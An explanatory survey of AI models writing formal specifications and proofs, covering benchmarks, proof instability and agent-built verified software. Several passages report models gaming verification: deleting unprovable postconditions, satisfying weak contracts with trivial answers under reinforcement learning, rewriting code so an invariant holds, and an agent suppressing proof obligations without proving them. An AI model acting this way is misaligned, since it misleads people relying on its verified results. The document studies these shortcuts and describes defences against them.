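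Faria and colleagues removed the contracts as well as the invariants from their 110 Dafny programs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then had to write both, using the comments and tests. Together they solved 47.3% of the programs at the first attempt, 94.5% within five attempts and 98.2% within eight. Each attempt ran both models, so eight attempts could produce 16 versions of a program. Without error messages, they solved only 57.3% within five attempts. The human-written solutions to the two unsolved programs, which compute modular powers and prime factors, needed 4 and 10 lemmas.

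The tests helped keep the models from writing contracts that were too weak, because Dafny checks a test against the method's contract and ignores the method's body. In one example, a search method was supposed to return the position of a value, or −1 if the value was missing. A generated contract also allowed results below −1. The method passed verification, but Dafny couldn't prove the test's claim about the result, so the attempt failed.

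Faria and colleagues found that 106 of the 110 generated contracts were logically equivalent to the human-written ones. Of the other four, three had preconditions that were too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strong. The researchers caught all four by adding test statements that should fail and checking that they did.

Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, uses annotations in a language called ACSL. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compared three language models with two rule-based tools on 355 C programs. The models wrote their annotations in one go, without a repair loop. One tool was a Python script that looks for common code patterns, and the other was Frama-C's RTE plug-in, which adds checks for run-time errors.

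The solvers proved an average of about 94% of proof obligations for DeepSeek-V3.2, 83% for OLMo 3.1 and 82% for GPT-5.2. One of the rule-based tools reached 99% and the other 72%, but the paper's tables conflict on which was which, so the script either beat all three models or came last.

These percentages are a poor measure of useful verification because each tool determined how many obligations it had to prove. Suppose a function has three array reads and one difficult postcondition. If the solver proves the three bounds checks but not the postcondition, the score is 75%, and deleting the postcondition raises it to 100%.

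### Writing the specification, program and proof together

The full version of VeriContest starts from a description in ordinary language. It has 1,006 programming problems from the competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces, and the model must write the specification, the Rust program and the proof. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2026:

| Task for GPT-5.5, one attempt | Share of problems solved |
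|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Prove a given program against a given specification | 13.8% |
| Write all three from the description | 6.8% |

An error in any part makes the whole attempt fail. The first three rates multiply to 7.7%, close to the result for the complete task.

Checking the generated specification is the hardest part of the evaluation. Xie and colleagues require the precondition to be equivalent to the reference, meaning that it allows exactly the same inputs. They turn the postcondition into a program and run it on a set of outputs, where it must accept every correct one and reject every incorrect one. Half of the problems have more than 2,600 incorrect outputs.

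This method also revealed 60 incomplete postconditions in drafts of the benchmark. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a value in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the value is missing. The draft postcondition didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted wrong outputs such as −9 and −8.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, tested a system called VCG on 687 of the LeetCode problems. Its agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, write specifications and programs in Dafny and repair the proofs, and a compiler then translates the programs into Rust. VCG made ten attempts at each problem:

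| Requirement, added to those above | Attempts that meet it | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,870 | 100% |
| Dafny accepts every component | 1,545 | 22.5% |
| The program passes hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.2% |
| The specification matches the reference | 535 | 7.8% |

The verifier's acceptance rate for VCG is 22.5%, almost three times the success rate on the complete task, so reporting only the acceptance rate would overstate success. The 229 verified programs that failed the hidden tests may have had weak specifications, but errors in the translation or the tests could also explain some of the failures.

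Vempaty and colleagues cite a complete-task rate of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 on the LeetCode problems. VCG's 7.79% is higher, but the two systems used different models and repair budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of VCG's design.

### When the reference specification is wrong

CLEVER is a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean. To count as a complete success, a model must prove that its specification is equivalent to the reference and that its program satisfies the reference. A specification that doesn't match the reference may still be correct. The original evaluation reported one complete success. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (May 2026) repeated the test with three coding agents that could use Lean's tools while they worked. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had 59 complete successes.

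Their audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. Fifteen references used "P and Q" where "if P, then Q" was correct. For example, a square root specification should require that if x is not negative, the result is its root. If it instead requires that x is not negative *and* the result is its root, no program can satisfy it, because a caller could still supply −1.

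In another 13 cases, the description allowed more than one reasonable interpretation, and the agent's interpretation differed from the one in the reference. Two problems were infeasible because they depended on unsolved mathematical conjectures.

The agents did much better on problems with sound references. The GPT-5.4 agent wrote and proved programs for 72 of 78 such problems (92.3%). When the agents could use their own specifications, the Claude agent completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%). This figure relies on the agents' judgement that their specifications were valid, though the researchers also inspected Claude's results.

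Even a proof of equivalence can be misleading, because CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either. Claude proved two such equivalences. VERINA, a similar benchmark with 189 Lean tasks, also compares specifications by proof but uses tests when the proof attempt is inconclusive. This avoids some failed comparisons, but the tests may miss a difference.

### Proof results for newer models

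The low proof rates on VeriContest are out of date. In October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all the programs in an earlier version of the benchmark. Their tool, Rust-Prover, translates each program and specification into Lean, and agents then write the proofs. The 1,007 problems produced 1,325 theorems, because some specifications had several parts.

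They also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs:

| Proof task | Model | Budget | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus, all 1,006 problems | GPT-5.5 | One attempt | 13.8% |
| Verus, sample of 200 | GPT-5.5 | Ten rounds of repair | 48.5% |
| Verus, 50 longest proofs | Claude Opus 5.5 | One attempt | 36% |
| Verus, 50 longest proofs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten attempts with feedback | 98% |
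| Lean, all 1,007 problems | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 official checks per theorem, with unlimited use of Lean between them | 100% |

The agents proved 71% of the Lean theorems at the first official check. Before submitting a proof, an agent could test and revise it many times and consult worked examples and other accepted proofs, so this rate isn't comparable with a first-attempt rate in Verus. A report of a repair budget should state what the model could do between attempts and include a limit on time or money.

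Opus 5.5's training data may have included the benchmark's Verus proofs, which had been public since May. According to Serbanuta and colleagues, no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before, though a model could still have reused a helpful invariant from the Verus proofs.

The translation into Lean also needs checking. The researchers tested 658 of the restated specifications on the benchmark's correct and incorrect outputs. For the other 349, they relied mainly on reviews by an AI agent, some of which covered only samples. In 27 problems, they had to rewrite part of the code or specification before the tool could translate it, for example by representing text as bytes.

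The median cost was $1.20 per proof, and the complete run cost $1,792. In a second run, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost fell to $643, though some usage records were missing.

Cheaper models also improved rapidly between generations. On ten theorems chosen to cover a range of difficulty, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort or above, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none of those it tried.

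Since the agents received the specifications and programs, these results don't measure the complete task, but they suggest that specifications are now a bigger obstacle than proofs. If a model matched GPT-5.5's rates for specifications and programs but never failed at a proof, it would complete about 56% of the VeriContest problems, assuming the failures are independent.

### Accepted programs with almost nothing to prove

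A high acceptance rate can also mean that the verifier had little to check. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts per problem.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
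| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The method's prompt probably explains much of this. Its example is a method without a postcondition, followed by test statements that Dafny checks only when the program runs. During verification, Dafny assumes that these tests pass. For most of the accepted programs, it therefore proved properties such as termination and valid array indices, but no postcondition about the result. The programs were still usually correct, with 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passing the basic tests, but the evidence for their results came from testing rather than proof.

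To find postconditions tied to the specification, the researchers used a simple program that searches for references to functions or predicates defined in the specification file. They point out that a postcondition without such a reference can still be meaningful. For a function that doubles its input, `ensures r == 2 * x` states the complete requirement, but the search would not count it. The 1.9% therefore does not measure how many programs had a useful contract. At most 5.3%, the share with any postcondition, had an explicit guarantee about their results.

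A contract can refer to the specification and still be weak. Suppose a predicate called `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result be at least 0. A method that always returns 0 can use this predicate as its postcondition and pass verification, even though the largest element of [5, 3, 7] is 7.

### How acceptance can rise while the proved property shrinks

If a model can prove 60 out of 100 functions against complete contracts, and the repair loop lets it edit those contracts, it can delete the postconditions it can't prove in the other 40. Acceptance may then rise from 60% to 100%, even though the verifier still proves only 60 functions correct. If the model also learns that shorter contracts pass sooner, it may drop postconditions it could have proved, and the number of functions proved correct will then fall.

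Protecting the contracts prevents this, but a model can still exploit contracts that were weak from the start. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write Dafny programs, giving it 1 point for a program that verified and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average score on 265 test problems rose from 0.022 to as high as 0.581.

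Some of this improvement came from weak specifications. For one packing problem, the contract required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. Tan's checks for altered contracts and disabled verification didn't catch these programs, because they satisfied the original contracts without using any forbidden commands. Tan examined the outputs for only five test problems in detail, so the share of the improvement that came from such shortcuts is unknown.

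Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the description and how much of the solution appeared in the specification. Of these, 1,149 passed. On these 1,149 tasks, training with verifier feedback over several turns raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Before measuring acceptance, a project can look for weak contracts by running each postcondition on deliberately wrong outputs, as Xie and colleagues do. The packing contract would have failed this test because it accepts every non-negative number. Contracts that give away the solution need a different check, but they matter less outside a benchmark. If the specification contains an executable function that computes the right answer quickly enough, calling it there is a good implementation.

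## Repairing rejected code and keeping it accepted after changes

The checker rejects some programs even when a strong model writes them, and somebody has to find the cause of each rejection before repairing the program. The same work recurs when a harmless edit or a solver upgrade makes an accepted program fail its check.

### Finding the cause of a rejection

AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six reasons why a SPARK check may stay unproved. The code may be wrong, the assertion may be wrong, or the program may lack an assertion that the proof needs. The other three are limits of the tool: its model of the program is too coarse, the prover runs out of time, or the prover can't find a proof.

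Testing can help to separate these cases. *Your Proof Fails?* (2015) describes a tool called STADY that works in three steps:

1. It searches for an input on which the program violates its contract. If it finds one, either the code or the contract is wrong.
2. Otherwise, it searches again, but lets called routines and loops do anything that their own contracts and invariants allow. A violation now means that one of these is too weak.
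3. If both searches cover every path and find nothing, the prover is the problem.

The earlier Dafny method for finding the largest element still correctly returns 7 for the array [3, 7] when its second invariant is removed. The wrong result, 3, appears only in the second search, so the remaining invariants are too weak. The searches are rarely complete for programs with unbounded loops, so finding nothing makes a prover limit more likely but not certain.

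The time a solver takes to fail is another clue. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues studied proofs that sometimes fail after harmless changes. In the Verus projects they examined, about 43% of the failures came within one second, almost none came between one and ten seconds, and the rest reached the ten-second limit. A quick "unknown" usually means the solver lacked a fact, so the programmer should add an assertion. A timeout usually means it had too many facts to combine, so the programmer should hide definitions the proof doesn't need.

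### Error messages that point to the wrong place

SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, splits a failed condition until it reaches the smallest part it can't prove, as *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (2021) explains. The Linux eBPF verifier, which tracks the possible values of each register along every path, is much less helpful. It reports the instruction where it stopped, but the fact it needed may have been lost much earlier in the program.

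*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that the verifier rejected although its source code was correct. The program computes the address of a packet's UDP header, which follows either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header, and checks that the address lies inside the packet. The compiler merged the two cases in a way that made the verifier treat the address as an ordinary number, so the verifier rejected a later line that reads from the address.

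The researchers collected 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections with one version of the kernel and compiler. In 191 cases (81%), the repair changed the program's source. In the other 44, the source was correct. The compiler caused 18 of these rejections, a misconfigured environment caused 14, and the verifier caused 12. Together, the compiler and verifier caused 13% of all rejections.

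The share of safe programs may be higher, because the researchers classified each case by where the repair was made. If a developer rewrote safe code to satisfy the verifier, the case could count as a programming error. All 72 workarounds that Jia and colleagues found were rewrites of this kind.

The verifier's error messages do little to distinguish these causes. In 47% of cases, the verifier returned only the general error code for an invalid argument, and the most common message covered 28 cases with nine different causes. The researchers' tool, bpfix, reads the verifier's detailed log and finds where the necessary fact disappeared. In the UDP example, it reports where the pointer became a number.

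Three models tried to repair 75 faulty programs, using either the original log or bpfix's diagnosis. A repair had to satisfy the verifier and pass separate tests. The table shows how many programs the two larger models repaired.

| Model | Log, one attempt | Diagnosis, one attempt | Log, one retry | Diagnosis, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 | 30 | 44 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 | 47 | 52 |

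The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, repaired none with the log and 8 with the diagnosis. GLM 5.2 gained more from a retry with the ordinary log than from the diagnosis on the first attempt, so better messages may help less when a gate allows many attempts. The researchers didn't test bpfix with developers.

### Repairs in order of cost

A real defect requires a change to the code. For other causes, it is usually cheapest to start by giving the verifier more information.

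Tightening a type may take only one line. Suppose a routine multiplies a percentage by 1,000,000 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the percentage can be any integer, the verifier cannot rule out an overflow. Declaring the percentage to be between 0 and 100 rules it out, but every caller must then supply a value in that range.

The next option is to improve the contract. In an example from the University of Edinburgh's *Spark verification features*, a procedure calls `Increment` twice on a number that is at least 2 below the largest integer. The first call is safe, but if `Increment` has no postcondition, the verifier has no information about the number after that call and rejects the second. Adding a postcondition that the number has grown by exactly one fixes this. For very small procedures, AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* describes the opposite repair, which is to remove the contract so that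 GNATprove can analyse the body at each call.

If a loop invariant is too weak, the author has to add the missing fact, as in the Dafny example. According to AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants*, GNATprove unrolls some loops automatically, and these need no invariant.

NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation*, part of its process for SPARK, also suggests strengthening a precondition or weakening a postcondition, but only if the new contract still suits every caller. A generator can safely make these changes to its own helper routines, because the verifier checks all their callers. The generator must not change the contracts that people wrote for the whole program.

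If the verifier has all the facts it needs but doesn't combine them, the author can add an assertion or prove a lemma. In one Verus project, the solver had trouble relating Verus's division function to the solver's built-in division. *Cazamariposas* found that adding one instance of the rule connecting them made the proof reliable.

Rewriting the code takes more work because the project has to test it again, and the new version may be slower. A stronger prover can make a rewrite unnecessary. The simplest way to strengthen the prover is to give it more time, which is worth trying once. But Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) found in *Mariposa* that raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds hardly reduced the share of unreliable proofs.

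Another solver may also help. In *Sundance*, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested solvers on 4,086 formulas from Verus projects that developers had already verified with Z3. The solver cvc5 proved 95.3% of them within 60 seconds. This suggests that a second solver is practical, but it doesn't show how often cvc5 succeeds where Z3 fails. If no solver succeeds, the developer can write the proof in a proof assistant.

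### When the model changes the program instead of the proof

A model in a repair loop can also get a program accepted by changing what the program does. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example from a routine that rearranges part of an array. The original code starts an index b at a + 1 and loops while b < n. If a equals n, b starts at n + 1, so the simple invariant a ≤ b ≤ n is false before the first pass. A correct invariant allows b to be n + 1 in that case. The model instead changed the code to start b at a, which made the simple invariant true.

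DafnyPro prevents this by using Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations from the model's version. It rejects the attempt unless the remaining code is identical to the original. Two other components help the model find a proof:

- A pruner deletes invariants that Dafny can't prove and tries again, because the postcondition may not need them.
- Eight general hints cover common gaps, such as asserting that an array equals its slice from the start to the full length.

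Claude 3.5 Sonnet verified 86% of DafnyBench with ten attempts per program, 16 percentage points more than with error messages alone. The hints contributed about 10 points and pruning about 3. Almost 4 points came from correcting 70 benchmark programs that didn't compile, rather than from better proofs.

An exact comparison also blocks useful code changes, such as adding a bounds test. A gate should therefore handle code changes separately, requiring either a new functional proof or a translation validator's approval.

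### Accepting code with an unproved check

If no repair succeeds within the budget, a project can still use the code in three ways:

| Exit | Running speed | Review | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time check | Slower each time the check runs | People decide what happens if it fails | The program detects the fault, but may have to stop or use a fallback |
| Reviewed justification | No effect | People check the argument, and again after relevant changes | Only as reliable as the argument |
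| Trusted interface | Little or no effect | People review and test the hidden code and its contract | The rest of the proof holds only if the contract is true |

How long a run-time check takes depends on the property. Checking an index takes one or two comparisons. But checking that an array of a million elements is sorted takes 999,999 comparisons, while a binary search of that array needs only about 20. Developers also have to decide what the program should do when a check fails, since a flight controller can't simply stop.

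A justification is a written argument that a check can't fail. If the argument is wrong, later proofs that rely on the check may be wrong too, so projects should report justified checks separately from proved ones. The SPARK reporting tool adacovex does this.

A trusted interface hides the difficult code behind a contract that the verifier assumes. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) gives an example of a faulty contract, for a Dafny function that searches part of a list. The contract guarantees an index between the two ends of the range, but no such index exists if the ends are neighbouring numbers. After such a call, the verifier can prove any statement about the rest of the program. One safeguard is to have the verifier try to prove "false" after a typical call. If it succeeds, the contract is contradictory.

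An untrusted generator may add run-time checks, subject to the plan for failures, but people should approve all justifications and trusted contracts.

### Why a harmless edit can break a proof

Moving a function or renaming a variable changes the order or names in the solver's input. The meaning stays the same, but the solver may apply the facts in a different order and fail to find the proof.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, explain one cause. To avoid endless chains of reasoning, a solver gives each expression a depth and stops at a limit. Suppose the limit is 3 and the solver has these facts:

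- f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0.
- Rule A: f(x + 1) > f(x) for every x. Each use adds 1 to the depth.
- Rule B: f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x) for every x. Each use adds 3.

Using rule A three times gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts f(3) < 0 and completes the proof. But if the solver uses rule B first, it reaches f(2) at depth 3. The next step, to f(3), would have depth 4, so the solver stops and returns "unknown".

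The researchers changed Z3 to record the smallest depth at which it has reached each expression. They tested the change on 55 difficult formulas, each in 100 equivalent versions. The number of formulas for which Z3 proved some versions but returned "unknown" for others fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts fell only slightly, from 1,813 to 1,779 out of 5,500 runs. The change has been part of Z3 since version 5.0.

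### How many proofs are unstable

The *Mariposa* study measured this problem on 17,043 formulas from six verified projects. It tested each formula with 60 reorderings of its assertions, 60 renamings of its symbols and 60 random seeds for the solver. Roughly, a formula counted as unstable if Z3 proved it in between 5% and 95% of the tests, or if the three kinds of change gave different results. With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of all formulas were unstable, as were 5.0% of those in the worst project.

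Even a small share of unstable formulas matters because a gate requires every proof to succeed. A project with 5,000 formulas would have about 130 unstable ones at the average rate. The problem is probably worse during development, since the researchers studied finished projects whose developers had already repaired the most troublesome proofs.

Solver upgrades can also break proofs. Between two Z3 versions released less than a year apart, 285 formulas went from stable to unstable. Researchers traced 115 of these to one change that added eight lines to Z3 and removed two. Three of the six projects studied were notably less stable with newer versions of Z3. A project should therefore pin its solver version and schedule time for each upgrade.

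The way developers write proofs affects how stable they are. On comparable features of the security monitor Komodo, 4.27% of formulas were unstable in the Dafny version but only 0.52% in a version restricted to decidable logic. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the logic may not explain the whole gap. Another project, vWasm, had almost no instability, but its developers had put a lot of manual work into limiting quantifiers and avoiding products of variables.

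Later studies tested several remedies:

- Removing irrelevant facts from the solver's input reduced instability by 29% for Z3 and 41% for cvc5. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78% of instability to such facts.
- *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposes rewriting each formula into a standard form. *Cazamariposas* reports that this reduced instability by 20% in one project but raised it by 76% in another.
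- Zhou and colleagues' own tool in *Cazamariposas* compares a successful run with a failed one to find the facts responsible. It repaired 70% of 615 unstable formulas, usually by changing how the solver handled a single fact.

Instability also affects other kinds of program analysis. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) tested 60,000 reordered formulas from model checking, symbolic execution and a solver competition. When formulas took longer to solve on average, their solving times also varied more relative to that average. Splitting a slow proof into faster parts may therefore make it more reliable as well.

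If a proof fails, a gate can safely retry the formula with a different order or seed. All the versions mean the same thing, so one successful proof is enough. The project should record the version that worked, but the next edit may break the proof again.

### A stress test for Lean proofs

Proofs in Lean can break too, because their steps often depend on how the program is written. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested this on 185 tasks from the VERINA benchmark. They used five kinds of edit to create 458 new versions of the programs, each proved equivalent to the original in Lean. They then checked whether the old proof still worked unchanged.

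The comparison covered 46 proofs written by people and proofs from three specialised models: DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, Goedel-Prover-V2 8B and Goedel-Prover-V2 32B. Two general models, Qwen3 14B and 32B, proved only five tasks each, too few for a useful comparison. The table gives the percentage of versions on which the old proof still worked, averaged over tasks.

| Edit | Versions | People | DeepSeek 7B | Goedel 8B | Goedel 32B |
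|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the result a local name before returning it | 180 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 178 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Swap operands, such as a + b to b + a | 50 | 18.2 | 54.5 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 32 | 66.7 | 100 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Move the "else" branch into a helper function | 18 | 18.2 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
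| All edits | 458 | 47.9 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 64.5 |

The first edit raises the overall survival rates because every proof survived it. Without that edit, the rates were 11.5% for people and between 32.0% and 43.8% for the models.

When the researchers compared proofs of the same tasks, the models kept an advantage of 16 to 20 percentage points across all edits. But there were only 21 to 25 such tasks, and half of their programs were one line long. The models proved 14–16% of all VERINA tasks within five attempts. The human proofs were also written to check the benchmark, not to survive changes.

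Most of the human proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its body. After an edit moves the body into a helper function, this step produces only the helper's name, so the next step has nothing to act on. Some model proofs instead state that the function equals its original body and have Lean confirm this by computation. This approach still worked after the move in all six tasks where it was used, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other approaches. But it failed in all three tasks where an edit swapped operands or reversed a condition, while proofs that used Lean's simplifier still worked after such edits in 17 of 19 tasks.

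### Mending a proof or generating a new one

Mandiga and Li tried to repair proofs that broke because of a new helper function by adding the helper's name to one command. This fixed 109 of the 139 failures to which it applied (78%), 51 of 54 in the human proofs and 58 of 85 in the model proofs. They did not test larger changes, such as a new algorithm or data structure.

The researchers didn't generate new proofs after the edits, so the test doesn't compare repair with regeneration. Serbanuta and colleagues' agents spent an average of about $1.35 per theorem, which allows a rough estimate of the difference in cost. At that rate, regenerating 100 broken proofs would cost $135. If simple edits repaired 78 of them, regenerating the other 22 would cost about $30. Both amounts are small, but a large system's proofs may take far longer, and repair preserves invariants that were difficult to find.

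A new proof may also be less stable than the old one. Where a specialised model had produced several valid proofs of the same task, at least one edit broke some of the proofs but not others in 54% to 71% of tasks, depending on the model. A project can therefore generate several proofs, test each on harmless edits and keep the one that survives most often.

It makes sense to try simple edits first, then ask a model for a new proof, giving it the old one as a starting point. If that also fails, the change to the code may have altered the program's behaviour, and the next step is to test the program against its contract.

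## The full cost of three projects written and proved by AI agents

Most of the costs in the previous sections come from experiments on short programs. Three projects from 2026 were much larger. At secunet, a German IT security company, AI agents wrote security software and proved properties of it. Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Claude to write proofs about open-source libraries. At the National Technical University of Athens, Claude proved one stage of a compiler correct. The secunet agents could shape their code to suit the checker, whereas the other two projects worked with code that already existed.

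### Secunet's security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of Ada, most of them in the SPARK subset. The code includes cryptographic routines, a certificate authority and programs for the protocols that protect web traffic (TLS), virtual private networks (IKEv2) and remote logins (SSH). It also includes a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system.

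All 49,280 proof obligations were proved, but most of the modules reached only the equivalent of SPARK's Silver level, absence of run-time errors:

| Part | Lines | Obligations | Obligations per 1,000 lines | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | 1,050 | Functional correctness for hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange; otherwise absence of run-time errors |
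| IKEv2 | 6,700 | 2,039 | 300 | Absence of run-time errors |
| TLS and chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | 230 | Absence of run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | 160 | Functional correctness for parsing; otherwise absence of run-time errors |
| SSH | 3,800 | 1,190 | 310 | Absence of run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | 2,800 | Functional correctness |

People wrote the code and contracts for the hash map, which accounts for 2% of the lines but 10% of the proof obligations. Without the hash map, the agents' code comes to about 75,900 lines. The line count includes contracts and other annotations, so it doesn't give a proof-to-code ratio.

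For each module, the agent started from a description or a published standard. It wrote tests, contracts and code, ran SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, and used the error messages to make repairs. It had a file of instructions on how to write provable SPARK and which repairs to try first, and it added what it had learned to the file after each project. GNATprove's solvers couldn't prove a lemma about byte positions or an identity about rearranging bits, so the agent proved both in Isabelle.

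A human supervisor chose between designs, reviewed specifications and stepped in when the tools' messages stopped being useful, but wrote no code or proofs. The project began with GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. Philipp noticed no change in quality.

### What the secunet figures include

Three modules, two for post-quantum key exchange and one for SSH, took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model usage, an average of a little over five hours and €50 each. If an hour of supervision costs €100, the supervision cost €1,600, more than ten times as much as the models. At that rate, halving the price of tokens would have saved €75, less than cutting one hour of supervision.

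Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times fewer hours than comparable work by hand. The estimate rests on a single comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to implement FrodoKEM, one of the post-quantum methods, and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision, which gives the factor of 40. The factor of 20 also allows for review and building the instruction file, which implies a total of about 12 hours.

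The comparison is between a supervisor's hours and a junior developer's. If the supervisor's time costs twice as much, a factor of 40 in hours becomes 20 in money, and a factor of 20 becomes 10. An experienced SPARK developer might also have needed less than six weeks. Even a tenfold saving would change which projects can afford a proof, but results from one module don't show how the saving varies between modules. They also give no estimate of the saving on proofs of functional correctness, because both versions of FrodoKEM were proved only to be free of run-time errors.

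### Defects that the secunet proofs did not cover

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, but the agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest. The code never overflowed or accessed an array out of bounds, so every proof obligation was proved. The smallest size also passed its published test vectors (inputs with known correct outputs), and only the vectors for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

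The SSH module had a subtler error. SSH derives its encryption keys by hashing a shared secret K, a value H that identifies the exchange, a letter X and a session number, in that order. The agent swapped H and X. The opening handshake still worked, since it depends only on H, but the first encrypted packet failed when the module was connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed the error, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

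Functional proofs don't cover timing either. A routine can return the right answer and still reveal a secret key if it runs longer for some keys than for others. secunet tested several cryptographic modules for such differences with two tools and required the code to pass. The agent also sometimes suppressed a proof obligation without proving it, so people had to review its work for this.

The project ran 1,600 tests, but the agent wrote some of them, and nobody audited these separately. If an agent misreads a standard, its code, contract and test can all contain the same mistake. Published test vectors and independent programs such as OpenSSH are therefore more useful than additional tests by the same agent.

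The programs also needed more work before anyone could use them in a product. The SSH, IKEv2 and chat programs are prototypes. The agent copied FrodoKEM's logic for each size instead of writing it once, so later changes will take more work. The Ada compiler isn't verified, and the proof doesn't cover the code for random numbers and network connections.

### No-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries

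Anthropic and Theorem proved a narrower property for much more code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for bugs by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

Each such test has an entry point, a short function that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for example to the parser in an XML library. The test program tries as many inputs as it can and reports any crash. Claude's task was to prove that no input can cause a crash, so people didn't have to invent a specification for each library.

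EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs don't cover library functions that the entry point never calls, and they don't guarantee correct results. For example, a parser that read every number as zero could satisfy them.

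The attempt to prove this property also uncovered bugs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that the random tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML library. If an input can crash a library, the proof can't succeed until somebody fixes the code, so the guarantee doesn't cover the old version.

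Two smaller parts of the project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the zlib compression format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal specification of Python. To check the specification, the project ran more than 1.7 million generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one, CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the remaining differences, roughly 850, were known edge cases. As with secunet's SSH module, only a comparison with an independent program could test the specification.

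### Why machine-code proofs are so long

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs for the 123 libraries fill about 180 million lines of Rocq. That is about 750,000 lines per entry point. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. By comparison, seL4 needed about 20 lines of proof per line of C, and one line of C usually compiles to several instructions.

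Much of the length comes from proving facts that a programming language normally supplies. Suppose a C program reads element i of an array of n four-byte integers. At the source level, the main condition is 0 ≤ i < n. On RISC-V, the processor design used in this project, a compiler can turn the read into three instructions:

1. Shift the bits of i two places to the left, which multiplies i by 4.
2. Add the address where the array starts.
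3. Load four bytes from the resulting address.

The proof must now show that neither calculation wraps around and that all four bytes belong to the array. It must also carry forward every fact about the other registers and the rest of memory that a later step needs. Writes require even more care because machine code uses addresses instead of variables. Each function keeps its return address in a register or in memory, and the proof must show that no write to an array can change it.

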